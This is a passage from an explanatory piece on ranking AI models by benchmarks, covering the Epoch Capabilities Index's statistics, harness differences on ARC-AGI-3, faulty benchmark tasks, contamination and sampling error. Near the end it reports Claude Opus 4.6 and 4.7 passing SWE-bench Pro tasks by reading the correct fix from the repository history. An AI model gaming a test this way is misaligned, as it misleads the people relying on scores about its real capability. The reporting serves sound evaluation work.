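Artificial Analysis has revised the index repeatedly as models have improved. Version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* reported that this version replaced three tests that the leading models had largely mastered with tests of economically useful work, reasoning, and recalling facts without guessing. In June 2026, version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).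 Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over 4,592 pages of documents, and put more weight on test sets that Artificial Analysis keeps private. Version 4.3 raised the share of benchmarks with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, as Artificial Analysis announced. Private tests are harder for developers to train on, but also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

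These revisions change what the index measures as well as how hard it is. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5, but we can't tell which model is better by comparing those scores. Revisions can also change how models rank against each other. The two in September erased a five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, leaving them tied. A shift that large would have been enough to reverse the top two models in November, or the next two. Anyone using the index in a study should take every score from the same version and state which version it is.

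Some users can replace a general index with one for their profession. Artificial Analysis also publishes these, with weights that reflect how often each ability appears in real tasks in that field. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives agentic knowledge work a weight of 30% and business knowledge 25% in the finance and accounting index, for example. These weights have a justification that readers can dispute, while giving four broad categories 25% each lacks that justification. The profession-specific weights are still only as good as the match between the benchmarks and the job.

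### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average requires a score for every model on every test. Artificial Analysis gets these scores by running the tests itself. The ECI uses whatever scores exist, though most combinations of model and benchmark have none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

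Item response theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show which was harder. Similarly, results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks and links to public code. Google DeepMind paid for the original paper, and two of its researchers were among the authors, so a developer whose models appear in the index helped create the method. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

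Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. It expects model m to score the following on benchmark b, with 0 for the lowest possible score and 1 for the highest:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

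| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For a model at 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by WeirdML's slope gives 0.368, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)), or 0.59. With ARC-AGI's slope, the product is 0.966 and the expected score is 0.72. (At 140, the rounded slope gives 24% for ARC-AGI instead of Epoch's 25%.) ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML, which works over a much wider range, but it is less useful for models far above or below that difficulty.

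The calculation also converts a benchmark score into a capability estimate. A score of 60% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 147, and the same score on WeirdML implies about 150. A model's results never imply exactly the same capability, so the index uses the capability that best fits all of them.

### From benchmark scores to an ECI score

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A score close to 0% or 100% shows that a benchmark was much too hard or too easy for the model, but not by how much. Epoch AI uses all of a qualifying model's scores, including the extreme ones. Anyone assembling a panel may therefore find that a model with many published results has no ECI score.

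Epoch AI then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The original version found the single best-fitting set of values. The current version is Bayesian and produces many plausible sets of values, which show how uncertain each estimate is. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes nothing about a model's developer, release date or training compute.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores the same, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every plausible set of values, and places the other models relative to those two. A model's published ECI is its average across the sets, with a 90% credible interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values. Here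 are some of the models in Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026.

| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |

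The top four are within 1.4 points of each other and their intervals are about six points wide, so the table doesn't firmly order them, though it does place all four above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overlapping intervals don't always mean the order is uncertain, because errors in the benchmarks' estimated difficulties affect several models at once. It is better to count how often one model scores above another across the plausible sets of values.

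Each model's interval describes its position relative to the two anchors, which have no intervals. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, is only 2.3 points wide, while the interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023, is 39 points wide. The index can also rank a developer's models in a different order from the one their names suggest. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 150.2 and the full-sized Inkling scores 148.7, though their intervals overlap so much that the full-sized model may well be more capable.

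Nobody sets the weights in the ECI; they follow from its equation. A score is most informative when a small change in capability would change it a lot relative to the benchmark's noise. Under Epoch AI's formulas, a score's influence on the estimate is roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p)/σ², where p is the expected score and σ is the noise at 50%. A benchmark on which a model should score 50% counts nearly three times as much as an otherwise identical one on which it should score 90%. With equal noise, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model near their shared difficulty, because its α is larger.

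A benchmark also tends to get a steep slope and low noise if it ranks models much as the other benchmarks do, so the ECI gives such benchmarks more weight. This makes sense if all the benchmarks measure the same thing, but one that measures something different will have little effect on the index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

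As with any refitted index, a model's ECI score can change even if its own results have not, because new results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. Researchers who use ECI scores should record the date they retrieved them.

### Evidence for a single dimension

A single number can summarise a model only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which they do. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks that had at least five models in common, and found a median of 0.73. It also calculated separate medians for pairs in the same subject category and pairs in different categories. These were 0.68 and 0.79, though Epoch's account is inconsistent about which median belongs to which group. Either way, the subject of a benchmark makes little difference to how closely its rankings match those of other benchmarks.

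The 0.73 depends on which models were tested. Any sensible benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so benchmarks that cover many years of models tend to agree. Epoch AI contrasts METR's time horizons, which covered models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, with Fiction.liveBench, which covered only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more from those of other tests. The median is therefore good evidence that an index can separate generations of models, but weaker evidence that it can rank this autumn's leading models.

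Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. Each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. If benchmarks were unrelated, no component would capture much. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the most important ones had similar weights, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics tier to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. This component looks like an average of the benchmarks, as a measure of general capability should.

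The analysis needed a complete table of scores, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. This probably makes the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are, because each estimate follows the pattern of the model's other scores.

### What a single number leaves out

The first component leaves half of the variation unexplained. Much of the remainder is noise, but a second component was borderline statistically significant. This component gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and playing the game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

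Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the errors of the ECI's equation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity.

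These models are a year or more old, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a similar division in September 2026. Their order on the ECI reversed when only software engineering benchmarks were counted. In a study with models from both developers, choosing a general index over a coding one, or the reverse, can therefore favour all of one developer's models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, performance on many tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models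 exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though such data may improve performance on other tasks too.

The difference matters for a claim about a capability effect. If the deep explanation is right, the honesty researcher can expect a ranking from one good set of benchmarks to hold for tasks outside it. If the contingent explanation is right, the ranking shows which developers have worked most on what benchmarks cover, and the same developers may simply have worked on honesty too.

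An obvious remedy is to give each model several abilities instead of one. With four, the expected score becomes an S-shaped function of

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

where each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is the importance of that ability to the benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers outside Epoch fitted such a model in the summer of 2026, with human test-takers included. Its four dimensions corresponded roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, and it predicted scores it had not seen much better than a one-dimensional version did.

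But the data were too sparse to determine four dimensions. Only 6% of possible scores existed, and repeated runs settled on different sets of dimensions until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. That last assumption is reasonable for forecasting, but a study that makes it can't use the results as evidence that new releases are better. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the models differently. Scores on four dimensions describe models more faithfully than one number does, but they give no overall order until someone decides how to weight the dimensions.

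### Size, and whether the statistics are worth the trouble

Models' scores on different tasks may correlate partly because of model size. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed open models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. In a factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns regards this factor as a proxy for scale, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on it.

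The figures support a weaker conclusion, because three quarters of the average correlation remained after the adjustment for size. Size itself also contributes to capability, so any good capability measure should correlate with it. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one, even in a version that ignored size. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, so how strongly one dimension dominates depends partly on the curve the analyst assumes. A study of open models of very different sizes should still report whether size alone would explain its finding.

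These statistical methods may change a ranking less than one would expect. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 4,272 models by their answers to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects from the benchmark MMLU. Its method estimates each model's ability in each subject, pulls these estimates towards one another, and gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.958 with a ranking by plain average score, and the two shared 19 of their top 20 models.

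Even at a correlation of 0.958, Spearman's formula gives a typical difference of about 357 places between a model's two ranks, or 8% of the list. In a panel of 20 models, the same correlation would mean a typical difference of one or two places.

Xie and colleagues also tried a version with one ability for all subjects, which is closer to the ECI's assumption. Its correlation with their preferred ranking was 0.938, lower than the plain average's, and 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. These models did well on questions that did not fit the common pattern, and the one-ability version gave many of those questions no weight. So if its assumptions are wrong, a more elaborate method can be further from a careful ranking than a simple average is.

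The conditions of the comparison favored averaging. Every model answered every question, all the questions came from a single benchmark, and 98% of the models were community variants of a few base models. Averaging can't handle the gaps in Epoch's data, and Xie and colleagues' result is weak evidence about averages of very different tests. But when every model has taken the same few benchmarks, a plain average is a reasonable choice, and readers can check it by hand.

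### Whether equal gaps mean equal amounts

Epoch AI says the ECI is an interval scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

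In the equation, equal gains in ECI have equal effects on a given benchmark, wherever the model starts. Ten more points multiply the ratio of a model's score to its shortfall from 100% by about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. The dispute is about whether equal gains in ECI are also equal gains in capability.

The assumed curve determines the spacing of the scale. Going from 50% to 52% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, but going from 95% to 97% corresponds to 2.5, because the logistic curve flattens near the top. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the spacing would be arbitrary. One could replace every capability C with g(C), for any function g that always increases, and bend each benchmark's curve to compensate. The expected scores would stay the same, but the gaps between models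 could become almost anything.

The ECI excludes such replacements by requiring every benchmark to follow the same curve, which may only be shifted or stretched. On that assumption, an improvement from 50% to 73% on a benchmark always represents the same gain in capability as an improvement from 88% to 95% on that benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose the curve because it is simple and because scores often follow an S-shape as models grow or time passes. This pattern in the scores is a good reason to expect some kind of S-shape on most benchmarks, but not to expect the same S-shape on all of them.

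Combining benchmarks is also difficult because their makers design them to separate the models of the day. According to Epoch AI, the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Around the same time, many new benchmarks appeared in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. Progress may really have sped up, or the new tests may have magnified differences the old ones would have missed. The slope parameter should correct for sharper tests, but it can do so reliably only if the assumption about the curve holds.

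Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but this may not independently confirm the acceleration in the ECI, because the two measures use nearly the same formula. METR's uses the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. On a fixed set of tasks, the logarithm of a model's horizon closely follows the share of tasks it completes, so a steady rise in that share appears as exponential growth in the horizon. METR's longer tasks also require more reasoning steps than its short ones, so the same change in the kind of test could have produced an acceleration in both measures.

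The time horizon also has odd consequences if it is treated as an amount of capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve, so the step between two neighbouring versions would be larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. Epoch AI puts them five ECI points apart, at 150.0 and 155.0, which is a quarter of the distance between its two anchors. The ECI gap is easier to believe, but only by intuition, since there is no outside standard to show which scale is right.

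These objections are serious for any claim that one gap is twice another or that progress has doubled in speed. They matter much less for the order of the models, because rescaling the scores with a function that always increases changes neither the order nor a lag measured in months. However, the ECI uses the assumed curve to compare models tested on different benchmarks, so a different curve could swap models with close scores.

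So the honesty researcher can still use ranks. If she also finds a straight-line relationship between honesty and ECI scores, she can report it as a fact about the scores, but not about capability.

### Developers' internal indices

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which used the company's own version of the ECI, is a ratio of two rates on the same scale. The choice of anchors doesn't affect the ratio, because changing the unit would multiply both rates by the same amount. The curve and the selection of benchmarks still affect it. If the tests that separate Anthropic's newest models are sharper than the older tests in a way that the slopes don't capture, the ratio will be too high.

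Outsiders can't compare an internal score directly with one of Epoch's, because each fit has its own zero and unit unless both use the same anchors. To convert between them, they would need internal scores for at least two released models that Epoch has also scored. If those models had 10 and 14 on the internal index and 150 and 158 on Epoch's, they could convert an internal score by doubling it and adding 130. But a straight line fits any two points, so they would need several more models to test the conversion. If it failed, the most likely reason would be that the two indices use benchmarks that reward different abilities, which common anchors wouldn't fix.

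Epoch can't test unreleased models, so it has no scores for them to compare. An internal index is therefore most useful for tracking one developer's progress. Anthropic could also run its internal benchmarks on competitors' released models, which would help it judge whether it has a significant lead over those models, but not over unreleased ones.

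## Testing under equal conditions, and telling real gaps from noise

If Anthropic ran its benchmarks on a competitor's released model, it would have to choose a set-up for that model, and the choice could change the score by tens of points. The score therefore measures the model and its set-up together. The largest part of the set-up is the harness, the software around a model during a test. It supplies the prompts and tools, controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next, and limits its time or tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write).

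### Two scores on the same day

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and goal by playing, and it scores well if it needs few actions compared with human players. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so it can continue.

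| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

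Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. In the Standard harness, Astra's score varies by 45 points depending on this setting, but the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter harness, the setting hardly matters because every score is close to the maximum. Two researchers could report scores for "GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" that differ by more than 80 points without either making a mistake.

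The dispute behind the two columns began with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of the problem to two features of that harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

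The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which would reverse the order of the two developers. But the 38.3% comes from the public games, while the official scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private. Even in the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the private ones (7.8%). If the new settings multiplied its official score by 2.9, as they did its public score, Sol would reach about 22% and remain behind Opus 5. This is a rough guess, because the multiplier may differ on other games, but it shows that the original comparison settles little about which model is ahead.

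### Equal treatment or best performance

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a shared interface allows a direct comparison between developers, since a model can't win just because its developer has better software engineers. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage these games without special help.

Testing every model in the same way can still favour some of them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation, and its products do the same. A harness that deletes this reasoning handicaps such a model more than it handicaps a model that has learned to write everything important into its notes. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format,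 but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

Testing for best performance is closer to the meaning of capability, which assumes a proper set-up. It also suits safety work, since a dangerous ability that appears only in a good harness is still dangerous. But it has no natural stopping point. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia in which Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. With enough engineering on both sides, Opus 5 and Astra would both finish at the top, and their scores would no longer show which model was stronger. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run code and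 wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize regards that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

The Standard harness compares models using the same bare interface, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. The second is closer to what a capability ranking should measure, but only if every model is tested with its own developer's features. The only clearly wrong choice is to compare scores from different harnesses. Many reports, including The Next Web's by its own admission, did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. Astra is far ahead either way, but the same mistake could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models. ARC Prize now publishes both results, so a researcher can rank the models in each harness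 and report whether the order changes.

### Attempts, filters and the choice of what to publish

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. Simon Willison noted on his blog that Astra scored 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs, "within four attempts". A model with a 60% chance of solving each task per attempt has a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Its four-attempt score would put it well ahead of a better model that scores 80% in a single attempt. A score from several attempts is also useful only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

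Safety filters make a developer's own results hard to compare with anyone else's. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI limits how the model responds to requests that could lead to advanced attacks, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. An outsider who runs such a test on the public model measures the model and its filter together. A capability ranking should use unfiltered results, which often only the developer can obtain, though a buyer needs the filtered ones. As with the persuasion tests that some models refused, a study that mixes filtered and unfiltered results will rank the more heavily filtered developer too low.

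Developers also decide which results to publish and how to describe them. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without naming the harness. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Another revision gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Some changes helped competitors, including two higher scores for Anthropic's models on a health benchmark.

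Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, call it "benchmaxxing" when a developer reruns tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that scores change because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that developers say what changed whenever they revise a figure. The changes in Fable 5.1's score fit his account at least as well as deliberate inflation, since the score partly recovered. But for a ranking, the size of the changes matters more than their cause, because a competitor's score that moves by five or ten points within days can't support a claim about a three-point lead.

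Unpublished results can also distort a ranking. When Astra came out, Claude Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3, as Willison pointed out, so readers couldn't use the benchmark for the comparison most of them wanted. A statistical index can work around scores that are missing by chance. But if developers leave out their weak results, the remaining scores make their models look stronger than they are, and the developers who leave out the most benefit most. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk for the ECI, which draws partly on developers' own reports. To reduce it, Epoch runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, where results appear whether they are good or bad.

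### Faulty tasks

Testing every model in the same harness doesn't correct faults in a benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the text of a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix, then checks the model's repair with hidden tests. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, such as one with a function named get_annotation that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

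The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score around 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement.

A faulty task that no model can pass lowers all scores equally and doesn't change the ranking, but one that only some models pass can distort it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the problem didn't mention. The model's reasoning recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months.

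OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

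The best model had scored 80.3%, so it failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, the broken ones it passed must make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Lenient tests, which accept incomplete solutions, explain some of these passes, but the agents found such tests in only 4.1% of the tasks. To pass the others, the model had to make a lucky guess or know something about the original fix.

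OpenAI has a stake in the matter, because its own models had done badly on SWE-bench Pro, but other benchmarks have similar faults. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models compare each task's instructions with its reference solution and scoring script. They found 12 faults in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. The instructions for one task were to analyse a heart recording sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a different file sampled at 100 hertz. These faults had remained even though nine subject experts took part in the original reviews. Auditing 50 tasks of another benchmark in this way cost less than $15, so researchers who rely on a benchmark can afford to check it first.

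### Why leaked answers can change the order

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions, their answers or close copies of them. OpenAI looked for it in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. Models from all three developers therefore had some contamination, but that doesn't mean it raised their scores equally.

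Suppose two models can solve 70% and 60% of a benchmark without help. If both have memorised the answers to a typical 20% of the questions, they will score 76% and 68%. The scores are too high and the gap is too small, but the order is right. If instead only the weaker model has memorised answers, to a typical 30% of the questions, it scores 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%. That makes 72%, which puts it ahead of the stronger model. The order is reliable only when the models have had similar exposure to the benchmark. Developers collect their training data at different times and filter it differently, and a newer model's data is more likely to include an old benchmark.

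Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to measure how much individual models depend on such exposure. One copy of a model passed each question on in full, and a second copy answered it. In other runs, one or more copies deleted parts of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material before passing it on. A model with no memory of the benchmark should do no better with the damaged versions. Many models did better, by differing amounts, which Song and colleagues attribute to fragments of the question triggering memories of the answer. But the experiment used only 100 questions and compared several rewordings with a single clean copy, so there are other possible explanations. For example, one rewording may restore or clarify what another lost. The results give some reason to trust one model's score less than another's even when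 the scores are equal, but they can't be used to correct each model's score.

Answers can also leak through the test environment. The software containers for SWE-bench Pro included each project's full version history, which contained the correct fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a review by the company Datacurve, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each passed tasks by reading the answer in more than 12% of the runs examined, while most other models ignored the history. A related presentation, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), put the rate of attempts to recover the answer at 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for OpenAI's GPT models. It gave no exact number of runs, and some of the attempts may have failed. Datacurve also has an interest in the result, because it promotes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Even so,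 a difference of that size between developers would distort any ranking that used the scores.

In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, rose from 65 points to 76, passing Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73, and landing one point behind Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests. The leak may not explain the whole change, because the two benchmarks also contain different tasks. Version 2.1 of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, included neither benchmark.

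A leak in the environment is at least easy to close. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up in which Epoch deletes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one set-up for all models, so that all at least have the same opportunities. Neither measure can remove what a model learned in training.

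Tuning to benchmarks is similar to contamination but milder. A developer can train heavily on material that resembles the popular tests without using their questions. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight models "tend to optimize on benchmarks more aggressively". If so, the capability gap between open-weight and closed models is wider than the gap in their scores, and Epoch's estimate that open-weight models trail by about three months is too short. A study that compares honesty in open and closed models would also place the open ones too high on the capability scale.

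### How much a three-point gap means

Suppose that a benchmark has none of these faults. Model A gets 80% of its 500 questions right and model B gets 83%. The questions are a sample of all those that its makers could have written, and another 500 would have given somewhat different scores. If a model answers a proportion p of all such questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of

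√(p(1 − p)/n)

That gives standard errors of 1.79 percentage points for A and 1.68 for B. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.79² + 1.68²), or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from −1.8 to 7.8 points. The result is consistent with B being well ahead or A being slightly ahead.

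But both models answered the same questions, so their errors aren't independent. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop and the gap hardly changes. The answers fall into four groups.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 45 | 55 |

Only the 75 questions on which the models disagree say anything about the gap. Give each question +1 if B alone is right, −1 if A alone is right and 0 otherwise. The average is 15/500, or 0.03, which is the three-point gap. The average of the squares is 75/500, or 0.15, so the variance for one question is 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.1491. Then

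standard error of the gap = √(0.1491/500) = 0.0173

The paired calculation therefore gives a standard error of about 1.7 points instead of 2.5, and an interval from −0.4 to 6.4. B's lead looks better supported, though the interval still just includes zero. At the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 640 questions for the interval around a three-point gap to exclude zero, compared with nearly 1,300 if the scores were independent. The paired method needs each model's result on every question, but many leaderboards publish only totals.

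Real tests of agents often have far fewer tasks. ASCII.jp gives Astra 57.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to its *Coding Agent Index 方法论* page, Artificial Analysis uses 66 tasks from the next version, 4.1, and gives the model three attempts at each. On a test of that size, the independent formula gives the gap a standard error of 8.6 points if the three attempts always give the same result, and 5.0 points if they behave like 198 separate tasks. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, because repeated attempts reduce the luck within a task but add no new tasks. A paired analysis would narrow the range, but a gap of 2.1 points would probably still mean little.

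### Ties, rank intervals and the chance of being ahead

A leaderboard ranks models in a single order, however small the gaps between them. It could instead report the probability that one model is better than another. If we start with no opinion about which of A and B is better, the probability that B is better on this kind of question is 89% by the independent calculation and 96% by the paired one. For two models with the same score, the probability is 50%.

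A test may fail to separate model A from model B, and B from model C, yet still separate A from C. For example, if the three score 80%, 83% and 86% on 500 questions, with independent errors, neither 3-point gap is large enough to distinguish from noise. The 6-point gap between A and C is, because it is about two and a half times its standard error. Any rule for sorting the three into tied groups will therefore misdescribe at least one pair.

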